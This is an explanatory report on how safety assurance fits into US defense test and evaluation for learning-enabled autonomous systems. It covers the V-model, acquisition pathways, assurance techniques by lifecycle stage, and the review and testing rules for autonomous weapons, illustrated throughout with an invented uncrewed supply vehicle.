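# Fitting safety assurance into test and evaluation when governments buy autonomous systems

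## What is being bought, tested and assured

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a machine that acts without step-by-step human direction and has at least one part trained from data. Some uncrewed trucks, aircraft, undersea vehicles and weapons fit that description. When a government buys one, officials have to decide whether it is safe and effective enough to hand to its users. Most of the evidence for that decision comes from test and evaluation, meaning the trials, simulations and analysis that a purchasing program runs from its first draft requirements until well after delivery. Defense ministries developed these routines for machines that a person operates and whose behavior an engineer specified in advance. The routines are poorly suited to a part that learned its behavior from examples. Understanding why requires some vocabulary and some knowledge of how military purchasing works,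 on which the United States has published the most detail.

### The machine and its learned component

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, which means that people have delegated a task to a machine, from artificial intelligence (AI), which is a means of getting the task done, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Machine learning is a family of AI methods in which the machine learns a task from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Because autonomy and AI differ, testers judge a learned component (the trained part of the system) mostly on its own performance, but they judge the whole system on whether it accomplishes its mission in the conditions of use. For example, a truck may brake too late even if its network can find nearly every person in a set of photographs.

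*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes two ways to build such systems, modular and end-to-end. In a modular design, sensors feed a perception subsystem, which builds a map and a model of the surroundings. A planning subsystem uses that model to plan a path the vehicle can physically follow, and a control subsystem turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. The learned components are usually in perception. In an end-to-end design, one trained network takes in the sensor data and directly outputs the steering angle or wheel torque. The paper covers only modular designs, partly because a person can tell what each component is responsible for and partly because modular vehicles were more common in industry and government in 2023. A tester can also check a modular design in parts, by comparing the perception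 output with what was really in front of the camera and then separately checking whether the planner responded correctly to that output. With an end-to-end network, most tests have to run the whole way from camera image to vehicle motion.

In an invented example, an army wants an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry supplies off-road. The vehicle has wheels, no weapons and nobody on board. A soldier gives it a destination, and it finds its own way there over tracks and open ground where other soldiers may be walking, working or lying in long grass. The design is modular. Cameras feed a neural network, the detector, which engineers trained on labeled images to find people. The planner and the brake controller are hand-written software. When the detector reports a person in or near the vehicle's path, the planner sends a stop command and the controller applies the brakes.

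The detector can fail by missing a person or by reporting one who isn't there. Ellis and colleagues observe that, for road vehicles, a needless stop probably does less harm than hitting a pedestrian. That holds for the supply vehicle too, though a vehicle that keeps stopping for bushes may leave a unit without water.

### Four words for checking

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the specification for the supply vehicle sets a maximum stopping distance on dry gravel, a test team brakes the vehicle on dry gravel and measures the distance it takes to stop.

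Validation checks whether the system does what its users need in real conditions. Suppose soldiers take the vehicle on a night resupply run and it stops whenever someone walks beside it. If the vehicle is meeting its specification, it has passed verification but failed validation, and the fault lies in the specification.

Test and evaluation covers gathering evidence and judging what it means. The test might be driving the vehicle toward human-shaped dummies in the rain and recording each one it fails to detect, and the evaluation would be working out whether those failures make the vehicle unfit for its task.

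Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in stated conditions, and the work that produces that confidence. An assurance team might combine the rain results with simulation runs, a review of the planner's code and a speed limit to argue that the vehicle is safe around people on a certain kind of terrain in daylight. The stated conditions matter because the same evidence may justify very little confidence about snow.

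### The V-model

Systems engineers often draw a development project as a letter V. Down the left side they write requirements and designs, starting from what users need and breaking it into ever smaller pieces. At the bottom they build the pieces: programmers write code and, for a learned component, engineers collect data and train a model. Up the right side they test the pieces, join them together and test the result, until the complete system is in front of its users. Each test on the right answers to something that somebody wrote down on the left at the same level. For the supply vehicle the pairs might look like this:

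| Left side: what engineers write down | Right side: the test that answers to it |
|---|---|
| User need: move supplies off-road without hurting anyone nearby | Soldiers use the vehicle on realistic resupply runs |
| System requirement: the vehicle stops before it reaches a person in its path | A test team drives the complete vehicle toward dummies on a range |
| Subsystem design: the planner orders a stop whenever the detector reports a person in the path | Engineers connect detector, planner and brake controller and play recorded images through them |
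| Component specification: the detector finds people at stated distances and in stated light | Testers run the detector on labeled images that its developer has never seen |

Writing starts at the top of the left column and works down. Testing starts at the bottom of the right column and climbs.

If a requirement is vague, the matching test has nothing to measure, so testers have good reason to be involved while the requirements are still being drafted. US policy tells them to start then, and to check that key technical requirements are measurable, testable and achievable. The Department of Defense says this early involvement has often been minimal on traditional programs, but considers it much more essential for autonomous systems because designers have to build in the means of testing them.

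Few software teams today go down one side of the V and up the other just once. Ellis and colleagues used the diagram to sort assurance techniques and made clear that they were not recommending it as a way to develop software. The Department of Defense wants to replace a sequence of separate test stages with overlapping ones that repeat as the system grows. But a team that goes around the V every few weeks still needs to know which requirement each test checks.

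### Who runs the tests

Contractor testing comes first. The company building the system runs the tests, usually on its own premises and with its own data. It knows the system best and also has the strongest interest in a good result.

Developmental testing helps the program office, the government team that manages the purchase, find faults and check the system against its specifications while there is still time to change the design. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, sort the many purposes of this testing into characterization (how exactly is the system behaving?), diagnosis (why isn't it behaving properly?) and certification (for instance, that the system is ready for the next kind of testing). Both worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the US government.

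In operational testing, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions, and an organization separate from the developer runs the trial. In the United States, each military service has its own operational test organization, and the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees the work for the defense secretary and Congress.

In live fire testing, testers fire at a vehicle to learn how well it survives, or fire a weapon at realistic targets to learn how much damage it does. The services run these tests too, and the operational test office again oversees them. Not every program needs them. If the army did fire at the supply vehicle, it could learn whether the vehicle stops or keeps moving when a fragment disables its camera.

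Two binding internal rules, called instructions, govern most of this. Instruction 5000.89, from November 2020, covers test and evaluation, and Instruction 5000.98, from December 2024, covers operational and live fire testing. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, lists both with their dates in its *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

### Pathways and decision points

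US documents refer to the same department as both the Department of Defense and the Department of War, and the name sometimes changes between versions of one document. On September 5, 2025, President Trump signed an order that allows "Department of War" as a secondary title, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). Only Congress can change the legal name, and a bill to do so had passed neither chamber when the data nonprofit USAFacts wrote *Department of Defense or Department of War*.

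The central rulebook for purchases is an example. Instruction 5000.02, the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), sets out the routes a program can take from idea to delivered equipment. The latest revision, Change 2, dates from April 8, 2026, and the Defense Acquisition University lists it as a Department of War instruction. There are six routes, or pathways. Four of them matter for autonomous vehicles and weapons, and the 2022 text of the instruction describes them roughly as follows:

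- Urgent capability acquisition, for pressing operational needs, aims to field something in less than two years.
- The middle tier of acquisition either produces a prototype that works in an operational environment within five years, or takes proven technology into production within six months and completes fielding within five years.
- Major capability acquisition, for large and lasting military programs, moves through analysis, design, integration, testing and production in a structured order.
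- Software acquisition delivers code in frequent increments, from small teams in which users and testers sit alongside developers.

The remaining two cover business information systems and the purchase of services.

The Defense Acquisition University's *Adaptive Acquisition Framework Pathways* encourages program managers to combine pathways. The supply vehicle's chassis could follow the major capability pathway while its autonomy software followed the software pathway. A new version of the detector might then arrive midway through a test campaign on the vehicle.

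On the major capability pathway, a program must pass three formal decision points. After Milestone A, it can begin maturing the technology and reducing technical risk. After Milestone B, it can begin engineering and manufacturing development, the phase in which the contractor designs the actual product. After Milestone C, it can begin production. An official called the milestone decision authority makes each decision. In the 2022 text, this official is the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for one top category of program and a lower-ranking official for most others. On the faster pathways, the responsible official sets decision points to suit the program.

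The pathways differ a good deal in pace. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, covers 104 of the department's most expensive programs, of which 75 were major defense programs, 23 were on the middle tier and six had yet to start. The major programs now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Use of the middle tier is growing, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies.

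The process that sets the requirements at the top of the V and the management of acquisition programs have also changed recently. From 2003 the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) identified gaps in what the forces could do and validated the capabilities that would fill them. The acquisition system then bought the equipment and a separate budgeting process paid for it, as the Congressional Research Service explains. On January 15, 2026, the Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced JCIDS, according to the Defense Acquisition University, though older guidance still refers to JCIDS. In November 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would take over from the existing program executive offices. Lopez (2026) reports in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* that program managers now answer directly to these executives.

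### Why learned behavior strains the scheme

Tate and Sparrow contrast autonomous systems with bridges. Engineers know before construction how much load a bridge will carry, so testing only has to check that the builders followed the design. Tate and Sparrow found no comparable engineering science for autonomy that would let anyone predict how well a system would perform its mission from its algorithm, training set and decision logic. Developers therefore have to experiment, and they continue experimenting past Milestone B, after which acquisition programs are expected to have mature technology and a predictable schedule.

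The burden of proof is also heavier. Tate and Sparrow point out that a rifle's safety certificate covers hazards such as the weapon exploding in the user's face, but not the user shooting at friendly forces, because the army deals with that through screening and training. An autonomous machine has no such user, so its design has to rule out many things a trained soldier would know not to do. Testers cannot prove that something will never happen, so they can only look for evidence that catastrophic failures, including unforeseen ones, are extremely rare.

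Much of the old approach still works in the supply vehicle. A reviewer can read the planner's code, find the rule that orders a stop and trace it to a requirement. The detector has no such rule. Its behavior comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and Tate and Sparrow describe the output of such networks as "hunches". Safety engineers traditionally start from an unacceptable outcome and work backwards to the conditions that could cause it, but this method tends to fail when it reaches the network. Faults are also harder to diagnose. If the vehicle fails to stop for someone, the fault may lie in the camera, the detector or the planner, and a detector fault could come from the algorithm, the training images or an ordinary bug.

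The vehicle could also meet more situations than any program can test, because light, weather, vegetation, clothing, posture and distance all vary at once. A car tire also faces more combinations of surface, temperature and moisture than anyone could try, but physics tells engineers which factors matter, so they can test a few well-chosen combinations and use statistics to fill in the rest. According to Tate and Sparrow, this works only if testers know the important factors, there are not too many of them, and performance changes smoothly between the tested points, or at least changes sharply only where testers expect it to. A learned component can violate all of these conditions. Ellis and colleagues describe learned models as brittle because slight changes to the input, whether from sensor noise or a deliberate attack, can upset the output.

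A learned component also depends on its training data in ways that a test score can hide. Accuracy on test images is a fair guide only if future images resemble them, and Ellis and colleagues warn that this assumption is especially weak for government systems in contested environments. The model may also have learned something other than what its developers intended. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a software agent has learned to reach a goal square on a grid, when it has learned to go to a green square. Similarly, a detector trained mostly on soldiers in helmets could be relying partly on the helmets, and no one would notice until it was used on images of civilians.

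Developers usually improve a learned component by retraining it. When a programmer corrects a rule in the planner, colleagues can see which lines changed and retest whatever depends on them. Retraining the detector on winter images may change parameters throughout it, so that it finds more people in snow but fewer at dusk, and test results from the previous version no longer establish how the new one behaves. The usual remedy is regression testing, repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked has stopped working. Tate and Sparrow expected this testing to continue throughout an autonomous system's acquisition, and often after users receive the system.

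## Where each assurance activity belongs in the lifecycle

A program office cannot run every check at every stage, and some checks lose most of their value if they come late. Ellis and colleagues tried to establish where each technique belongs by sorting published techniques along the V-model under three headings. Development covers design and integration. Acquisition covers test and evaluation, since their paper uses the term only for the stage at which a buyer tests something already built. Sustainment covers handover to users, operation and maintenance.

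### The original mapping

The development techniques change how the system learns or how engineers construct it. Some come from research on AI safety, which aims to make software agents do what their designers meant without harming anyone. Others rely on human feedback, in which a person demonstrates the task, takes over when the machine goes wrong, or ranks its attempts. Ellis and colleagues concede that most of the safety work concerns agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward in artificial environments. The supply vehicle's detector learned from labeled images, so much of that work would not help it. Cost-sensitive learning might help, because engineers would train the detector with a heavier penalty for missing a person than for a false alarm, and accept more needless stops in return.

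Uncertainty estimation also falls under development. It estimates how uncertain each output is, and separates uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that it would not. For example, a detector that has seen few pictures of snow needs more of them, but extra training images are unlikely to help if fog completely hides a person from the camera.

The last development technique is formal synthesis. Engineers write safety constraints in a mathematical language, and an algorithm produces a controller that satisfies them by construction. The guarantee holds only for the environment the engineers modeled. Many of the methods can handle only static environments, which rules out a field where soldiers are walking about.

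Ellis and colleagues list four assurance activities under test and evaluation: standards, software testing, automated test generation and metrics for machine learning. Traditional software testing tries to cover a program's possible paths and inputs systematically, which is infeasible when the inputs are camera images. A color image of only 256 by 256 pixels can take 16,777,216^65,536 different values, a number with more than 473,000 digits. Testers therefore need tools that search for the inputs most likely to cause a failure, and metrics that summarize performance over a large sample.

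The sustainment techniques work while the vehicle is in use. A run-time monitor is a simpler, checkable component that watches the system and triggers a safe response when the system is about to break a limit. Resilience techniques keep an impaired system running at reduced capability. If dust covered the cameras, for example, the supply vehicle could estimate its position from its wheel rotations instead. Ellis and colleagues found little technical research on resilience for learning-enabled systems. They concluded from their own reference list that most research had gone into development and that testing and sustainment needed more. That is awkward for a government buyer, because the contractor mostly controls the development techniques.

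### What is under test, and how far testers can see into it

Ellis and colleagues also sort techniques by the unit under test, which can be the whole system, a learned component or a traditional component such as the brake controller. For a learned component, they suggest measures such as how well it performs in a changed environment, because a successful mission may reveal little about the component itself. For example, the supply vehicle could finish twenty runs without touching anyone because its detector is excellent or because the route was empty.

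White-box techniques, such as tracing the planner's stop rule through its code, require access to the source code or a model of the system's workings. Black-box techniques, such as driving the vehicle at dummies and recording where it stops, use only inputs and outputs. Ellis and colleagues consider white-box techniques better for components and black-box techniques often better for whole systems.

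The pairing is loose, because the most common test of a detector, running it on images it has never seen, is a black-box test of a component. Some tests also need access that neither label covers. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes an example from a program of university research for the operational test office. To learn which conditions matter to a detector's performance, the researchers trained 31 versions of one on an open set of satellite images of aircraft, leaving one condition, such as a season or a type of terrain, out of each version's training data. Leaving out particular image resolutions, terrain types or hours of the day significantly affected all three performance measures. Season affected only recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. The researchers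 compared only outputs, but a government tester could not repeat the experiment without the training data and the means to retrain the model.

### Where the mapping gives way

Ellis and colleagues call their mapping preliminary. Formal methods, for example, span all three phases. The paper assigns synthesis to development but suggests that formal verification, which checks whether an existing design satisfies its specification, may suit the buyer's testing better. It describes run-time monitoring as a similar check carried out during operation.

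Later guidance applies formal methods even more widely and describes their limits more plainly. Under the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), analysts can apply them to the programs that clean and load the training data, to the program that trains the model and, with more difficulty, to the trained model. Analysis of conventional software can begin as soon as someone has written a specification, but a neural network has no behavior to analyze until it has been trained. A 2018 tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, but the department describes scaling problems with other methods. It also notes that most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. For the supply vehicle, it is realistic to aim for a proof about the planner's stop rule but not for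 a proof that the detector finds people, partly because nobody can define mathematically what a person looks like.

Standards are just as hard to place. Ellis and colleagues discuss them under test and evaluation, refer to that discussion as part of development, and add that standards may apply to the other phases too. They surely do, because a contractor who first reads a safety standard when testing begins may find that it requires design records nobody kept.

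Much of the trouble comes from assigning each technique to a single stage. A run-time monitor operates during sustainment, but engineers have to design it during development and testers have to test it before anyone relies on it. Uncertainty estimates also span several stages, since engineers build them in, testers compare them with the detector's real errors, and users see them as warnings.

Integration is a bigger gap. Ellis and colleagues include it in their development phase, but none of the techniques they list there tests whether the joined parts work together. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues at Virginia Tech (2023), treats integration and deployment as a separate stage between the component and post-deployment stages. At this stage, engineers often compress a model to fit on a smaller computer or convert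 it to run on a different platform, which usually changes its results slightly. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center found that testers struggle to tell an acceptable change from a serious error. Some defects only slow the model down, without changing its results. If the supply vehicle is moving at five meters a second, a detector that takes a tenth of a second longer adds half a meter to its stopping distance. The center also found much less research on testing at this stage than on testing components.

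Ellis and colleagues left a case study to future work, and later publications supply only parts of one. The satellite-image experiment covers a single component. MITRE's *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023) follows three uses of AI through the whole lifecycle (recognizing tanks in images, sorting Arabic documents and proposing battlefield plans), but none of them controls a machine that moves.

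### Other ways to divide the work

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, starts its process earlier than Virginia Tech, with requirements and the contract. It then treats the model as a subsystem with its own test requirements, and places formal developmental and operational testing after the model tests. The process uses three documents, all begun during planning. A data card records the data's source, cleaning and labeling. A model card describes the model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. An evaluation card sets out how testers will judge the model and records the results. The test team reviews the data and model cards throughout the process.

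For a program manager, the main change is in the contract, because a supplier is unlikely to hand over such records unless the contract requires them. MITRE also wants test specialists involved before procurement and some key data held in reserve. It expects programs that work this way to be more likely to finish on time and within budget. In September 2023 it was still looking for four or five programs to try the process, so those benefits had not yet been demonstrated.

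Virginia Tech's three stages affect the budget more than the contract. If converting a model can damage it, the manager needs money and time for tests after conversion, and an agreed limit on how much performance may change. Maintenance also has to start long before delivery, because the software libraries that models depend on change quickly. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center reports that incompatible versions can introduce bugs and raise costs.

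The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divides testing by subject instead of by date. The frameworks it announced in May 2024 (CDAO, 2024) cover the model, systems integration, human-machine interaction, and operational testing, and they overlap in time. According to the Department of Defense's summary, the operational framework applies to any test in realistic mission conditions, including tests during development. This is broader than the usual meaning of operational testing.

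A manager following CDAO would staff these subjects in parallel. Users would try early prototypes before the formal trial. The integration framework does set one condition on order: the system should be stable and the learned component should have completed its stand-alone tests before engineers combine the two. Otherwise a fault could come from either.

Ellis and colleagues say little about human interaction and list no technique for testing whether users can work with the finished machine. CDAO's human-interaction framework covers the subject through 13 concepts, including workload, awareness of the system's limits, and whether users' trust matches the system's real performance. CDAO also wants training quality judged on representative users, not on engineers or hand-picked crews. For the supply vehicle, that could mean testing whether an infantry soldier knows, after a short course, that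 the detector is weak at dusk.

### Retraining and the V-model

All these schemes keep some kind of division. Advocates of a "continuum" of testing object to finishing one stage before starting the next. *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (2023) criticizes the usual sequence for gathering limited information from a few expensive events and for not explicitly accounting for systems that learn and change during development and after delivery. According to the article, combining some of the tests does not solve these problems, because the process stays largely serial, and developmental and operational testers still use separate evaluation frameworks. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) also urges the department to stop thinking of testing as a single event.

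Planners using a traditional master schedule assume that they know every task in advance and that each task happens exactly once. The Department of Defense considers this assumption generally unjustified for machine learning, because developers usually train several models before one is good enough. It suggests marking each test activity as one-time, repeated or nearly continuous.

The Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment, the Pentagon office promoting the continuum, largely accepts that lifecycle stages can repeat. Its *Developmental Test & Evaluation as a Continuum* criticizes a "serial interpretation" of the V diagram and proposes collapsing the diagram into parallel work on a shared digital model without giving up good systems engineering. The department's AI guidebook, written to support the continuum, still arranges its planning advice under early development, detailed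 design and post-fielding, with repetition inside each stage.

So the dispute is more about the time and work needed to repeat the stages than about the shape of the diagram. Stand-alone tests of a model are mostly automatic, and a team might repeat them overnight. Tests take more time and manual work to prepare and run as the setting becomes more realistic, and the Department of Defense acknowledges that going back to retrain and retest a model conflicts with the wish to get on with the rest of the design. If engineers retrain the supply vehicle's detector every month and a full campaign of range tests takes three months, the range results will always describe an old detector. The program can release new versions less often, or it can justify carrying some range evidence over to the new version. Teams can readily repeat the quick, automated stages, but somebody has to decide which changes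 are big enough to warrant another round of the slower ones.

The continuum's most useful tool for a program manager is probably the integrated decision support key, a table that links each upcoming decision to the information needed to make it and the tests that will supply that information. The manager draws it up with the chief developmental tester, the chief engineer and a representative of the operational testers. Starting from the decisions makes it easier to spot tests whose results won't be used and decisions with no planned evidence.

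### The activities in order

Besides the milestones, two decisions matter here. At the operational test readiness review, officials judge whether developmental testing has gone far enough for operational testing to begin. At the full-rate production decision, they use the operational results to decide whether to build in quantity. The table below shows roughly where the activities fall on the major capability pathway. The techniques come largely from Ellis and colleagues, and the stages and formal decisions come largely from the Department of Defense. Programs on faster pathways would attach the same evidence to their own decision points.

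| Activity | Stage | Unit under test | Evidence produced | Decision served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of requirements for testability | Before early development | Whole system, on paper | A feasible test for each requirement | Milestone A |
| Identification of hazards | Before early development, then updated | Whole system in its mission | List of hazards and the measurements they call for | Milestone A; approval of the test strategy |
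| Data review | Early development; again when data change | Training, validation and test data | Gaps, labeling errors, overlap between sets, signs of tampering | Milestone B |
| Comparison of prototype models | Early development | Candidate learned components | Results on the same representative data | Which approach enters detailed design |
| Cost-sensitive training and human feedback | Detailed design | Learned component | Training records; change in the mix of errors | Choice of model |
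| Uncertainty estimation | Detailed design; continues in use | Learned component | Stated confidence compared with real errors | Readiness for integration; limits on use |
| Formal synthesis | Detailed design | Planner or controller | Design that meets its constraints under listed assumptions | Acceptance of the design |
| Formal verification | Detailed design and testing; again after changes | Planner, monitor or small network | Proof of a stated property, or a case that breaks it | Readiness for integration; Milestone C |
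| Tests on an independent test set | Detailed design; after each retraining | Learned component | Error rates, broken down by condition | Readiness for integration |
| Check after compression or conversion | Integration | Model on the vehicle's own computer | Changes in output, speed and memory use | Whether to install this version |
| Staged integration tests | Integration | Component inside an increasingly real system | Faults traced to a part or a connection | Move to the next stage; Milestone C |
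| Automated test generation | Integration and developmental testing | Whole system, mostly in simulation | Situations in which the system fails | Operating envelope; choice of range tests |
| Range trials | Developmental testing | Whole system | Measured performance against specifications | Milestone C; readiness review |
| Human-interaction tests | First prototypes through operational testing | Users and machine together | Workload, errors, trust compared with performance | Readiness review; fielding decision |
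| Checks against standards | All stages | Whole system and its development process | Record of compliance and exceptions | Certifications before operational testing and fielding |
| Operational testing | After the readiness review | Whole system with typical users | Mission results in realistic conditions | Full-rate production; fielding decision |
| Assurance case | Begins in design; updated throughout | Whole system for a stated use | Argument linking safety claims to evidence | Safety approval for trials; fielding decision |
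| Run-time monitoring | Built in design, tried in testing, active in use | Whole system in operation | Log of limits approached and safe responses | Fielding decision; continued use |
| Resilience tests | Developmental testing; continues in use | Whole system with faults | Loss of performance and time to recover | Operating envelope; continued use |
| Monitoring for drift | After fielding | Learned component and whole system | Performance over time against a set threshold | Continue, restrict or retrain |
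| Regression testing | After every change | Changed part, then whole system | Comparison with the previous version | Release of the update |

The data review comes early because a bad set of images can make every later score unreliable. Testers want the test images to differ from the training images by the right amount. If a contractor photographed both sets in one field on one afternoon, a high score is weak evidence that the detector will work in other fields. A detector trained without arctic scenes will fail a test made up entirely of them, and the engineers will learn little from the failure. Measures of similarity exist, but the Department of Defense describes them as a current research topic. It also finds hardly any metrics for whether the data match the conditions of use, so for now experts have to judge. Soldiers who know the terrain should take part because they may notice what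 the images lack, such as people lying down.

In staged integration, engineers first run the detector in a digital simulation of the vehicle. They then connect real hardware, such as the onboard computer and brake controller, to the simulation. After that, they test the detector in a prototype vehicle and then in a pre-production one. Suppose the detector passes in simulation, but the vehicle stops late once the real computer is connected. The engineers have changed only a few things since the last good result, so they can first check the processing speed or the link to the brakes. If they had gone straight to the finished vehicle, the fault could have been in any part of the system. If the fault turns out to be in the model, they may have to return to the training data and repeat the stages.

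Monitoring for drift, a gradual or sudden change in performance, starts when soldiers have the vehicle. Drift can occur without any change to the software, for example when a unit receives new camouflage clothing that the detector was not trained on. Testers and users agree in advance on the performance level that will trigger action. The vehicle cannot report people it fails to detect, so someone has to measure performance by reviewing recorded images or running periodic checks with dummies. If performance falls below the agreed level, the program can confine the vehicle to routes without people on foot while engineers retrain the detector and repeat the earlier tests. The Department of Defense therefore tells programs to keep paying for test teams, tools and facilities that they might otherwise cut back or close after fielding.

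## What US defense authorities require before fielding

The army could field an unarmed autonomous supply vehicle without approval from the Pentagon's top leaders. If it mounted a machine gun on the same vehicle and let the software choose what to shoot at, four of the department's most senior leaders would have to approve it, two of them twice. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires this extra approval and applies only to weapons. Other requirements depend on what a program costs, which acquisition pathway it follows and what kind of machine learning it uses, so two similar machines can be fielded on quite different evidence.

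### Which weapons need senior review

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if a supervising operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a certain formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

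If a soldier marks one truck on a screen and the armed version of the supply vehicle follows that truck and fires at it, the use is semi-autonomous. If the soldier sends the vehicle into a valley to destroy any armored vehicle it finds, the use is autonomous, even though the camera, detector and gun are the same. The department treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous when deciding whether to review it.

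The classification depends on intended use as well as engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the American defense company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission by themselves. In 2023, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A program that relies on such a restriction should be able to show what enforces it. Testers can try to defeat a software lock, but they have far fewer ways to test a standing order to the crew.

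Autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense exempts four groups from these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against equipment, such as incoming missiles, when an attack leaves little time to react or threatens to overwhelm the defenses
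- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The armed supply vehicle would probably qualify for the third exemption if its gun fired only at drones attacking the vehicle and a soldier could stop the gun in time. It would lose the exemption if the gun could also select people as targets.

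Exempt weapons still go through testing and ordinary acquisition approval. The directive also calls for a written record of why a weapon is exempt, made before formal development and again before fielding. A military service that is unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, whose members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and operational test offices and from the Joint Staff.

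The directive excludes some systems, including unarmed platforms, mines and cyber capabilities. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, although the agency has been actively involved in using armed drones.

### The review before formal development

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Formal development starts at Milestone B for a major program. For other programs, it starts after the preliminary design review, at the end of the technology maturation phase.

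There is no finished weapon to test yet, so the three reviewers judge mainly the design and the plans. They must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must be able to complete an attack within the time and area its users intend, and otherwise break off or ask an operator before continuing. Its design and planned use must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Safety features, cybersecurity and protection against tampering must reduce the chance and consequences of failure. The reviewers also need a preliminary legal review and, for a weapon with AI, plans for following the department's AI ethics principles.

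The last item requires plans to establish through testing that the weapon is reliable, effective and suitable in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. The standard of proof rises with the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could cause.

The directive attaches no number to that standard. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, since a weapon that never fired would have the lowest risk. In practice, the program manager has to propose figures and persuade the reviewers that they are strict enough. For the armed vehicle, one figure might be how often the detector may mistake a farmer's tractor for an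 armored vehicle.

### Operational and live fire tests

Most of the testing happens between the two senior reviews. The Department of Defense requires realistic developmental and operational testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, regardless of its acquisition pathway or whether the Pentagon's central test offices oversee it. The tests must include analysis of unexpected behavior and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy software with new input data.

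Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, adds requirements that the department cannot remove by rewriting a directive. Under section 4171, a major defense acquisition program may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small early run, until it has completed initial operational testing. The director of the operational test office must approve the test plan in writing before testing begins. Afterwards, the director gives the defense secretary and the congressional defense committees an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the equipment is effective and suitable for combat.

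An assessment based only on computer models, simulation or design documents does not satisfy the law, even though simulation is often the only affordable way to try an autonomous system in thousands of situations. A program can use simulated runs to choose its field trials and to support the conclusions it draws from them, but it still has to run the trials.

Section 4172 sets a similar limit for live fire testing. It requires realistic survivability tests of major vehicles and weapon platforms that have features to protect their users in combat, and lethality tests of major munitions and missile programs. The secretary can waive the full tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. An uncrewed vehicle may fall outside the survivability requirement because it has nobody on board to protect, but a new missile it carries could still need lethality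 tests.

Both sections restrict production in quantity, but neither forbids fielding outright. A program can give its early vehicles to a unit before operational testing is complete. If it does, the director must send Congress a report as soon as practicable.

Many autonomous systems will fall outside these sections. A program counts as a major defense acquisition program mainly because of its expected cost, and a few hundred supply vehicles or several thousand small drones may cost too little. Congress has also excluded programs on the middle tier and software pathways from the definition, which matters more as the middle tier grows. The director can still designate a smaller program for oversight, and then approves its operational and live fire test plans. Without that designation, an inexpensive weapon must still undergo operational testing under Directive 3000.09, but the military service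 buying it can approve the plan and judge the results without an independent report to Congress.

### Kinds of AI that the test manual covers

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), turns these general obligations into procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, covering test planning, datasets and operational measures. It applies on every acquisition pathway and, unlike the directive, also covers unarmed machines, including the supply vehicle.

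The manual is binding on the whole department, unlike guidebooks, which are advisory. The director of the operational test office must approve any departure from it for systems on the office's oversight list. The manual also restates that the under secretary for research and engineering approves the developmental part of the test strategy for the top category of program under oversight.

The manual took effect on December 9, 2024, but whether it remains in force two years later is unconfirmed. The department has since replaced its requirements process and revised its central acquisition instruction, so a program office should check the manual's status before basing a contract on it.

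Despite its broader title, the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer. The department considers this the most mature area for operational testing. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. It also excludes generative AI, which produces new content such as text or plans, and "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to extend the manual once test procedures for these methods mature.

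Systems that use the excluded methods still need testing. Title 10 does not distinguish between kinds of machine learning, and Directive 3000.09 requires testing of any AI in a weapon. But programs have no equivalent mandatory procedures for testing these systems, and the operational test office has no specific rule to enforce.

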